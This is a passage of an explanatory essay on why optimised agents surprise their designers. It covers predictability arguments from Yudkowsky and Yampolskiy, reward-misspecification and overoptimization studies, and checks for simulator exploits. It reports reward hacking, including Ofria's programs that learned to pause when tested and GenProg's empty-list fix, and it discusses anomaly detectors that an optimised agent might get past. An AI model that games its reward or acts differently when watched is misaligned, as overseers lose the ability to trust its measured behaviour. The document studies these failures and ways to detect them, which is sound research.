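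A sceptic could reply that the algorithm only tried many things and kept those that scored well, and that people call the result creative because they had not thought of it themselves. Much of this objection is right. A solution's originality depends on whose knowledge it is compared with. Mario Krenn's program, for example, surprised him with a technique that other physicists had used some twenty years earlier. Whether a solution is effective depends on the standard, since the 20-metre lens met the written specification but would be useless in a camera. Calling a solution creative also doesn't explain how the search found it, whereas the number of attempts or the size of a region in the search space sometimes can.

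The objection about the designer's ignorance is weaker when a whole profession shared that ignorance, as with Move 37 and the 1990 lens contest. Nobody knew the solution in those cases, which is equally true before any human discovery. A sceptic can still insist that creativity requires intention, but that is a disagreement about the definition of creativity, which further experiments would not settle.

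The claim that agents are hard to predict holds either way, because it is about what people don't know. Someone who bet that the robots would weave towards the lamp would have lost whether or not looping counts as creative. But the objection affects how much each case proves. Sims's twitching swimmers and the 20-metre lens show only that designers failed to check something they could have checked easily. Move 37 is stronger evidence that prediction is difficult, because no Go expert in 2016 could have supplied the answer.

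## Must a more capable agent be harder to predict?

By 2016 AlphaGo played Go better than the experts who failed to foresee Move 37. This suggests that, besides wide search, surprise may arise because a weaker mind cannot work out what a stronger one will do. If this is true in general, agents should become harder to predict as they improve, however carefully their designers think beforehand.

### The argument from chess

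The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in two essays. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what he means when he calls Garry Kasparov a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move, he would name the best one he could find, whichever of them was playing. His belief is about the outcome of a game between them, which he expects to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

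Yudkowsky can predict how the game will end without knowing any of the moves, because he needs to know only that Kasparov wants to win and is good enough to do it. An astronomer, by contrast, predicts where a planet will be by calculating its path step by step.

The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* explains why people can't predict the exact moves of an agent more capable than they are. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance, although they knew it would try to win. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write the story he had proposed about the first human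 with amplified intelligence.

Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. You are then equally uncertain about both opponents' next moves. But if Deep Blue plays a move you gave a 1 percent chance, you should expect to do worse than before, because the move probably has a strength you missed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one, so your chances improve.

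Readers of Yudkowsky's other essay, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), argued about a similar player, which imitates Kasparov by choosing moves at random according to a forecaster's probabilities. One reader objected that it would make dreadful moves only if the forecaster had given them too much probability. This is right for moves that the forecaster can recognise as dreadful. But a beginner who cannot tell good moves from bad can do no better than give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5 percent, and a player who uses those probabilities will soon lose. Another reader imagined Kasparov setting the probabilities himself, which would make the random player very strong. The difference in strength between a strong player and its random imitation therefore depends on how much the forecaster knows.

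### Unpredictable steps without superior skill

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. The friend only has to know the streets, not be cleverer than you. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* made a similar point with a thermostat. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

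A second reader pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine even though its path is very hard to calculate. AI Impacts, a research organisation, estimates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, it has grown about 244 million times, so an initial uncertainty the width of an atom becomes a couple of centimetres. Nobody can measure the ball's starting position more finely than the width of an atom, so greater intelligence would not help anyone predict its path.

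An observer can thus predict the result but not the steps, even when the agent is no more capable than the observer. Chess is a better example because both players see the whole board and know all the rules. If one player still cannot predict the other, the reason is more likely a difference in skill or thinking time.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the argument into a formal claim. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction for a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

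1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The second step works only if the person can predict, in time to act, what the superintelligence would do in the person's situation. The third step measures intelligence by decisions alone, however the person reaches them. By that measure, someone who looked up every move in an enormous book would count as a brilliant chess player. This is a reasonable way to measure strength at chess, but the argument depends heavily on this definition of intelligence.

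The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it means only that a person will get at least one prediction wrong. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the paper under a later title, which accordingly refers to predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats both the proof and this concession.

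You can predict most of a player's moves and still be much weaker than that player. Suppose you have a 95 percent chance of predicting each of a champion's moves, independently of the others. Over a game of 40 moves, your chance of predicting all of them is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, and on average you would get two wrong. If you played the moves you predicted, those two might be enough to lose the game. So the proof doesn't rule out very good forecasts of a much stronger agent.

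Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. If this were true, more capable agents would always be harder to predict. But the proof doesn't establish this rule, because it doesn't show how many actions a person will fail to predict or whether that number grows as the agent becomes more capable.

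### Predicting an agent with a copy of it

A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. In principle, someone could, but if a program examines 100 million positions before a move and a person needs one second for each, the calculation takes a little over three years. The chess argument therefore assumes that the predictor has no more time or computing power than people normally have at the board.

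Researchers who study simulated agents can find out what an agent will do by running a copy of the finished policy in its simulator, with the same random numbers if it chooses partly at random. Even a simulated pinball would repeat its path, because the computer stores its starting position exactly.

Someone with a copy of a finished policy can run it to find out what it will do in a particular simulated episode, even if it is more skilled than they are. This is consistent with the chess argument, because someone who consults a copy of Deep Blue can play as well as Deep Blue. A copy helps less if the agent will face a human opponent or a real environment that nobody can copy.

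### Why undecidability matters little here

Yampolskiy supports his claim with two results about computer programs in general. The first is Rice's theorem, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a particular output. The second is Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to learn what some programs do is to run them. Lehman and colleagues used a similar result to argue that evolution in a computer can surprise its programmers.

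Rice's theorem depends on the fact that some programs never stop. If a program has not produced a certain output after a billion steps, an observer may be unable to tell whether it ever will. A game of hide-and-seek, however, ends after 240 moves, and each move takes a limited amount of calculation, so anyone can find out whether a seeker will ride a box in a given game by running that game.

The same holds in principle for every game the agents could play, because a computer stores each starting state in a finite number of bits. But if 20 numbers of 32 bits each describe the starting state, there are 2⁶⁴⁰ possibilities, more than 10¹⁹², and nobody could run them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, not undecidability. A forecaster can often reduce that computation by testing a sample, or avoid it by reasoning, as in the calculation that a tall pole scores well by falling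 over.

Training runs also stop, so undecidability does not make their results unpredictable either. Wolfram's idea is more relevant, because there may be no quicker way to find the exact policy than to train it. But a forecaster rarely needs that much detail. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some automata were predictable on a larger scale even though there was no shortcut for predicting individual cells.

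### Surprising agents that were not clever

Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents had about 1.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They were not more intelligent than the people who made them, so the unexpected strategies they found do not show that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one.

After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers may well have played better than a researcher could have with a joystick. A defender of the chess argument might reply that this skill is what matters, and it could explain why nobody could predict each push of a box. But it does not explain why box surfing surprised the researchers, who understood the trick easily once they saw it.

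Supporters of the chess argument recognise that wide search can also cause surprise. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital article, according to which an AI that searches parts of a domain that people find hard to handle could be unpredictable "while still being dumber or less competent overall than a human". Move 37 illustrates the chess argument better, because experts could not judge the move even after seeing it.

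Predictability also depends on where the agent can act. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over. The designers of a simulated agent have a similar advantage because they wrote the list of actions it can take, but box surfing shows that they may not foresee every combination of those actions.

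Even a prediction that the agent will succeed can be wrong if the forecaster is mistaken about what counts as success. Deep Blue's programmers wanted it to win and programmed it to look for wins. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, someone who trusted the agent's skill would have correctly predicted a high score but might have wrongly predicted that the boat would finish the race.

### Abrupt changes as agents become stronger

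The chess argument compares an agent with the person watching it. In practice, people often forecast an agent's behaviour from that of weaker agents, and they can be wrong even if the stronger agent is still far less intelligent than they are.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how behaviour changes with capability. They used simulations of road traffic, the response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes, plus the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a "true" reward, representing what a designer wanted, and one or more flawed proxies. They trained agents on the proxies and then measured the true reward. The largest neural network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

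| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
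| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that were joining a motorway from a side road. The designers' aims included short journeys, but the agent's proxy reward was based on high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars join, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the cars stopped on the side road.

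A made-up example shows why stopping a car on the side road can score well when the score is average speed. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. If one more car joins and slows everyone to 18, the average is 18. If that car stops on the side road instead, the average over all 21 cars is about 19, even though the stopped car never arrives.

In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network tightened social distancing earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the larger network imposed restrictions when there were few visible signs of infection, which could be politically damaging, and the proxy did not include that damage.

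More capable agents didn't always do worse. In Riverraid, a game about flying a plane over a river, one proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game. Some agents also found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them earn reward without flying.

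The results also depended on how the researchers measured capability. The proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight looked harmless when they varied only the size of the network. But when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. In one traffic experiment, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

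Checking whether the two rewards usually rose together would not have ruled out these problems. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, even among trained agents that did badly on the true reward. A correlation measured on one policy covers only the situations that policy reaches, and a stronger policy may reach others.

The study does not show how common abrupt changes are, because the researchers chose the nine proxies themselves. A change may also look abrupt because nobody tested the network sizes in between. But the results support the researchers' warning that extrapolating trends will not catch every case of reward hacking.

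These results give less support to the idea that people cannot predict a mind stronger than their own. The networks were small, and one that the researchers used as a trusted example had only four hidden units. A traffic engineer looking for ways to raise the average speed might have thought of stopping the cars on the side road. The larger networks were harder to predict from the behaviour of smaller ones, but probably easier to predict from the reward function, because they came closer to maximizing it.

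### Smooth curves for average results

Research on language models has found more regular patterns. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied training against a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from examples of preferred ones. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They could then train a policy on a proxy and check the result against the gold model.

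They measured how far training had moved the policy from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. With d = √D, the gold reward gained through reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data used to train it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 when D is about 20, and it is back where it started when D is about 148. For any positive α and β, the whole gain disappears when D reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

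After estimating α and β from measurements, researchers can therefore use the curve to predict roughly when further training will start to do harm, but not what the worse answers will look like. Gao and colleagues regard this overoptimization as a special case of specification gaming.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curve on methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using judgements by the language model GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The curve again fitted well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results do not favour Gao's formula. A common way to exploit such judgements is to write longer answers. When the researchers corrected for length, overoptimization remained and may have become worse.

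Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined a question that the earlier work had left open: how the result depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one question. If the data contain M comparisons between pairs of answers, and training may move the policy by a divergence of at most K, the expected gain is at most

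σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

This closely resembles the bound σ√(2 ln N) on the largest of N random errors. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. The data give no useful information about any other answer, so the policy's expected gain cannot exceed what the best relevant answer would give. More training does not help once K exceeds the logarithm, and until then more data helps little.

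Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. If data are the limiting factor, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 should raise the gain by only about 25 percent. The law concerns the gain a policy can achieve, so unlike Gao's curve, it does not describe the decline after the peak.

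Smooth curves and abrupt changes are compatible, partly because they describe different things. Gao's curve shows an average over many questions as training moves the policy further from its starting point. Pan and colleagues mostly compared networks of different sizes, each on a single task. If a model's behaviour changed suddenly on each of 1,000 questions, but at a different point in training for each, the average could still change smoothly. A forecaster could then predict the average accurately but be badly wrong about how the model would answer a particular question.

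### When competence makes behaviour easier to predict

Arbital acknowledges that Vingean uncertainty may not hold in games simple enough for people to know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player will complete a line if it can, and otherwise block a line if it must. A beginner might miss either move, so the stronger player is easier to predict.

A common model of imperfect choice shows when this happens. Suppose that an agent chooses between two actions, and that one of them is worth Δ more than the other. The agent chooses the better action with probability

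1/(1 + e^(−sΔ))

where s represents its skill. If Δ = 1, the agent chooses the better action 73 percent of the time when s = 1, and 99 percent of the time when s = 5. As the agent improves, a forecaster who knows which action is better becomes more accurate, going from 73 to 99 percent. A forecaster who has it the wrong way round goes from 27 percent to less than 1 percent. If the two actions are equally good, greater skill makes no difference to either forecaster.

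Real games show signs of the same effect. A player on the chess site Lichess writes that stronger opponents' first moves are more predictable because they know more opening theory. This is one player's view, but strong players have good reason to choose openings that others have tested thoroughly. A Go professional would probably have found AlphaGo Zero's openings easier to predict in the middle of training, when it had rediscovered the standard corner sequences, than at the end, when it had dropped some of them.

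In other games, the best player has to be unpredictable. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, giving each option equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. An observer can guess the next choice correctly only a third of the time on average, but can still predict that the player will break even in the long run. A weaker player who favours rock is easier to predict and to beat.

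Capable agents may also adopt similar methods outside games. An example on Arbital is a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, because that is useful for many purposes. Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, so even he thinks some of their behaviour is predictable. The hide-and-seek experiment offers modest support for convergence on methods, since agents in all three training runs learned to build shelters and surf on boxes. But all three runs used the same arena rules and learning algorithm, so the similarity is weak evidence about agents in general.

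The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. This works for agents in the real world, but it could mislead someone forecasting what a simulated agent will do. Real physics would have ruled out both Sims's twitching swimmers and box surfing.

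## What helps to find unexpected solutions in advance?

Real physics is a poor guide to what a simulated agent will do, but researchers can use it to check a trained agent's behavior. If the agent's body gains energy without a source, the agent has probably found a fault in the physics engine. Like most checks researchers use, this one needs a trained policy, so it can't forecast the result of training. It can still expose a trick before anyone relies on the policy.

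### Watching episodes and reading scores

Krcah did not understand why his repaired fitness function had failed until he watched the creatures move. Watching can expose a trick whatever its cause, if the viewer knows the task and happens to see an episode in which the trick occurs.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to play eight Atari games. One policy it found for Q\*bert exploited a bug that makes the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly. The team ran this policy for 30 episodes that differed only in their starting conditions, and it scored low in 22 of them. Someone who watched one random episode would have had a 73 percent chance of missing the exploit, and someone who watched five would still have had a chance of about 21 percent.

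The viewer could have used the scores to choose which episode to watch. The scores averaged 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050. When no score can fall below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average usually means that a few episodes scored far more than the rest. Watching the highest-scoring episode would have revealed the bug at once.

The hide-and-seek paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, predicts that judging agents' progress by watching them will become "intractable" in larger environments. The paper also tracked summary measurements, but when the seekers learned to surf, boxes moved only slightly more during the main part of the game. The hiders' reward was also a poor guide, because it kept falling even after they discovered how to defend against surfing.

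### Checking energy, momentum and the time step

For one time step of length h, the motors at a body's joints supply the energy

W = h(τ₁ω₁ + τ₂ω₂ + …)

where τ is the torque of each motor and ω is the speed at which its joint turns. Friction and drag against still surroundings only remove energy. If nothing else pushes the body, its total energy, including any stored in springs, should therefore rise by no more than W. A larger rise points to an error in the engine.

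This check would easily have caught the can that shot out of a basket in the benchmark study by Zhou and colleagues, because the can's kinetic energy rose about 12,000-fold in one time step. Small energy errors are harder to catch. Drag takes energy from a swimmer at every stroke, so if an error adds less energy than drag removes, the swimmer's total energy stays within the limit. To find such an error, the tester also needs to know how much energy drag removed.

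Box surfing would pass the energy check, because the force that moves the agent counts as a motor and its work is already part of W. A momentum check would catch it, since that force pushes the agent forward without pushing anything else back. But ordinary walking in the first game would have triggered the same warning, and the designers would probably have ignored it because they had chosen this simple way of moving their agents. A tall creature that falls over, or an arm that flips a brick, breaks no physical law and passes both checks.

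Running the policy again with a shorter time step exposes errors that grow with the length of the step. The policy should still choose actions as often as before, so only the physics changes. Comparing average scores works better than comparing exact movements, because contacts can turn tiny differences into large ones even when nothing is wrong. The slower simulation adds little computing time, since the tester needs it only for the final check, not for training.

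This test would probably have exposed Sims's twitching swimmers, but not the oversized PhysX threshold that launched the can, because that threshold stays the same at any step length. The tester also has to know what step length the engine actually used. Kaup, Wolff and colleagues (2024) report in *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* that the game engine Unity lengthens the time between simulation frames when a scene becomes too demanding. The physics might therefore be coarser when a policy trains in a crowded scene than when the tester runs it in a simple one.

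### Running the policy in a second engine

If a policy relies on a fault in one physics engine, it should do worse in an engine without that fault. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) measured how well policies transfer between engines, although they were not looking for exploits. They used five standard tasks and seven learning algorithms, two or three per task. For each combination of task, algorithm and engine, they trained 100 agents from different random starting points and tested each agent 100 times in every available version of its task.

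The table gives average scores for some of the combinations. TD3, PPO and SAC are learning algorithms, and the "ant" is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Task and algorithm | Training engine | Score in the training engine | Score in the other engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum, TD3 | Bullet | 182 | 2 |
| Balancing a pendulum, TD3 | MuJoCo | 199 | 112 |
| Balancing a double pendulum, PPO | Bullet | 1,855 | 95 |
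| Balancing a double pendulum, PPO | MuJoCo | 1,709 | 1,141 |
| Ant, TD3 | Bullet | 2,012 | −1,407 |
| Ant, TD3 | MuJoCo | 600 | 345 |
| Ant, SAC | Bullet | 956 | −155 |
| Ant, SAC | MuJoCo | 138 | 448 |

Agents trained in MuJoCo usually kept a good part of their score in Bullet, while agents trained in Bullet nearly always failed in MuJoCo. Another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, had versions in Bullet, in the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) and in equations written directly into OpenAI Gym. PPO agents trained in Bullet scored 195 in Bullet but only 26 in Gym and 13 in ODE. Agents trained in ODE averaged 118 in Gym, though some transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

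The agents trained in Bullet may not have learned to exploit it, because their scores in a second engine collapsed even on pole balancing, a task that offers little to exploit. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro suspect the cause is a difference in how each engine implements the motion. For the ant, they point to a simpler explanation, that most of the observed variables in the Bullet version are dummies. An agent that has learned to act on one set of observations may fail with another even if the physics is identical. A low score in a second engine is therefore a reason to investigate, but a weak one unless only the physics differs.

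Some software makes such a controlled test easier. According to Kaup and colleagues, the robot simulator Gazebo lets users switch between several engines, and five of the nine frameworks they reviewed fully support both common file formats for robot models. They also complain that researchers often don't describe their simulation software in detail, which makes it hard for others to repeat the test.

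Zhou and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by placing the same can in the same positions in PhysX and MuJoCo with no robot present. This isolated the contact error, but they already knew where to look. A second engine doesn't help if both engines share a fault or if the designer's own rules cause the trick, as with a tall pole that falls over in any engine.

### Randomising the simulation

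Developers can also vary the simulation during training, for instance by changing friction or object weights in each episode. A trick that works only under exact conditions then fails too often to be a good strategy.

How often it must fail depends on how much it pays. Suppose that an honest policy scores A in every version of the simulation, while an exploit scores B in a fraction q of the versions and nothing in the rest. The exploit still wins on average if

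qB > A

If normal walking covers 20 metres and a collision error throws the robot 100 metres, exploiting the error gives a higher average distance whenever it works in more than a fifth of the randomised simulations, assuming the robot covers no distance in the rest. Randomisation therefore works best against exploits that work in few versions of the simulation or add little distance.

A policy with memory may do better still. If it can identify the version from the first moments of an episode, it can use the exploit where it works and walk normally elsewhere. Its average is then qB + (1 − q)A, which is more than A whenever the exploit beats normal walking. In the example, an exploit that works in 5 percent of versions would raise the average from 20 to 24 metres.

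The hide-and-seek experiment varied the arenas and teams but not the physics, and this variety helped the agents discover strategies, including box surfing. The walls seem to have mattered most. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, agents still went through all six stages when every team had one member and the number and shapes of the boxes were fixed, but without walls they reached at most four.

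A method meant to make a policy robust can also bring out more exploits, because an agent that meets more situations has more chances to find them. This helps someone who is testing a simulator. But less varied arenas also produced unexpected behavior. In two of the arenas without walls, the hiders ran away behind boxes that they carried as shields, a trick that a tester using only the most varied arenas might have missed. It makes sense to vary the arenas widely when searching for exploits, and to vary the physics when trying to stop a policy from depending on them.

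### Trying the policy on real hardware

A real robot cannot draw energy from a rounding error, so a trial on hardware catches every trick that depends on false physics. It also catches many harmless mismatches, such as a motor weaker than its simulated version, and the tester has to work out which kind caused a failure. Hardware trials are slow, and a bad policy may break the machine. A short series of trials can also easily miss rare faults. A fault that appears in 1 percent of episodes has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in 50 episodes.

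An agent can still exploit mistakes in the reward on real hardware, because a real brick is as easy to turn over as a simulated one. Real hardware also has peculiarities that a search can exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only on that particular chip and at the temperature of his laboratory. It worked less well when he disabled parts that were not wired to the main circuit, so it evidently depended on some subtle electromagnetic link with them. Testing the same chip in the same room would not have revealed these problems, so a useful hardware test needs multiple machines and settings.

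### Using agents as game testers

If search is good at finding faults, developers can use it to look for them. Feldt proposed using evolution to test software after it exploited a number overflow in his simulation of aircraft brakes. Lehman and colleagues report that others later recognised his papers as important early work in search-based software engineering.

Bergdahl and colleagues tried something similar with learning agents at Electronic Arts. They built four small test levels. The first had the wall that agents could walk through, and the second added five areas where a player gets stuck. The third required jumping and climbing, and the fourth added moving platforms. An agent earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. It always started in the same place, so it had to explore the level itself.

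To find the places where players get stuck, the team plotted where agents were when their time ran out. The points clustered in all five of these places. The scripted characters that studios normally use follow a map of walkable routes, which rarely covers such places because nobody expects players to go there. Timeouts are a convenient signal because software can record them without identifying the cause. Finding the missing wall took more interpretation, because the agent just earned its reward sooner, and a person had to notice on a map of its movements that the route passed through something solid.

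Bergdahl and colleagues also suggest using training time to judge how hard a level is. Agents needed about 88 million frames to reach 80 percent of the maximum reward in the level with the missing wall, 299 million in the climbing level and 342 million when platforms moved. If agents master a level much faster than its designer expected, it might contain a shortcut. Feldt became suspicious of his result for a similar reason, because it came so quickly.

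Agents trained this way tend to find faults that help them reach the goal or trap them on the way. They may repeatedly walk past a broken wall if there is nothing to gain behind it. Because the team planted the faults, the experiment doesn't show how many unknown faults agents would find in a finished game. The team recommends using the agents to supplement scripted tests, not replace them.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

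In some tasks nobody can watch every episode, and the outcome that matters is hard to measure. Pan and colleagues tested whether software could detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, which people had checked and found acceptable but not outstanding. They used policies of different sizes from their traffic and COVID-19 simulations. One researcher labelled the policies acceptable or problematic according to their true reward, and the team left out ambiguous ones.

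Their detectors follow the unknown policy through an episode. At regular intervals they compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the state it has reached. One measure is the Hellinger distance,

H = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for the same action, and the sum runs over all actions. It is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they never choose the same action. Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each policy with the average of the two. The detector then takes either the mean of these values over the episode or their range.

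Pan and colleagues compared pairs of policies, one problematic and one acceptable. The table shows how often each detector gave the problematic policy the higher anomaly score. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, aims wrongly weighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
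| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic at a bottleneck, aims wrongly weighted | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did poorly on at least one task. The detector that worked best on COVID-19 was the worst at recognising problematic policies when the reward measured speed only near the merge, so a developer with a new task would not know which to choose. The better results are also less reliable than they look. The first task had only seven problematic and three acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, so a single pair changes the result by almost five percentage points. All three detectors had an F1 score of 0.824 on this task, the same score as labelling all ten policies problematic.

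These detectors measure how different a policy is, so they can flag a better policy as well as a worse one. A larger network that drives better than the trusted one will also choose different actions, and Move 37 would have looked highly anomalous to a detector trained on human games. The 2026 audit of a learned simulator for the ANYmal robot instead measured how far the situations a policy encountered were from the recorded data. A developer can use this distance to tell when the simulator is extrapolating beyond its data, but it would not reveal a trick that uses only situations similar to the recorded ones.

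### Why one repair may not be enough

Removing the cause of a trick, once a check has exposed it, may not prevent others. In the search for new carbon structures, according to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists complained about the atoms piled on one point, and William Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The repaired model then let through another impossible structure.

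A search returns the best candidate it finds. If a model contains ten impossible structures that all score better than any real one, removing the first just makes the search return another. After one repair, the physicists could not tell whether one such structure remained or hundreds, and they gave up.

Developers can roughly estimate the chance that another run will find a new exploit by running the search many times from different random starting points and recording which exploit each run ends with. The standard statistical estimate is the number of exploits seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If four exploits have each appeared once in ten runs, the chance is about 40 percent. The estimate applies only to that kind of search, and a stronger algorithm may find other exploits.

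Q\*bert had at least two largely unrelated exploits. Besides the blinking platforms, the algorithm found that the agent could lure an enemy into jumping off the edge after it, collect points for the kill, and repeat this instead of finishing the level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points to win it back, in which case the trick obeys the game's rules and there may be nothing to fix. Lehman and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, write that a known bug keeps the game from counting the lost life. Either way, preventing this exploit would not have affected the blinking platforms, which appear only after the agent completes the first level. A list of known bugs would have included at most one of the two exploits.

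Changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour sometimes works. GenProg, an evolutionary program that fixes faulty software, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. When asked to repair a program that sorted numbers badly, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests counted an empty list as sorted. When researchers on another project limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues say that in all these cases the researchers eventually got working repairs by one of these two methods.

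Letting a check decide which candidates survive is riskier, because passing the check then becomes part of the task. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than their parents. The programs' speed stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

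Ofria then varied the test's inputs to match the normal environment. Certain tasks sped the programs up, and the programs evolved to perform these only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster. Pan and colleagues expect a similar problem if developers train agents against an anomaly detector, and say the detector would have to withstand an agent optimised to get past it. Ofria finally succeeded when he dropped the separate test, tracked how fast the programs copied themselves in their normal environment, and removed any that outpaced their ancestors.

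## How far do these cases generalise?

Ofria's self-copying programs are known outside his field largely because other researchers collected stories of surprising results and published the best ones. Many of the cases in the earlier sections became widely known in the same way. Such collections show that unexpected solutions occur in many kinds of system, but not how often. Recent tests of agents built on language models come closer to measuring this, because some testers count every attempt, including those in which nothing unexpected happens.

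### How the collections were made

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

Victoria Krakovna started her list in April 2018 with 30 examples gathered from several earlier lists. She invited readers to submit more, and two years later she and her colleagues put the total at around 60. She accepted only cases of specification gaming, not behaviour that was merely surprising, so she was deliberately collecting failures.

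Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They posted the call on social media and wrote to researchers they thought had a suitable story. Ten of their 26 anecdotes, including box surfing and the circling boat, come from interviews, papers and posts that were already public. They count the other 16 as new, though some, such as Marc Lanctot's memories of Move 37, add first-hand detail to a published case. They mostly left out tests staged to see whether a model would deceive or threaten someone.

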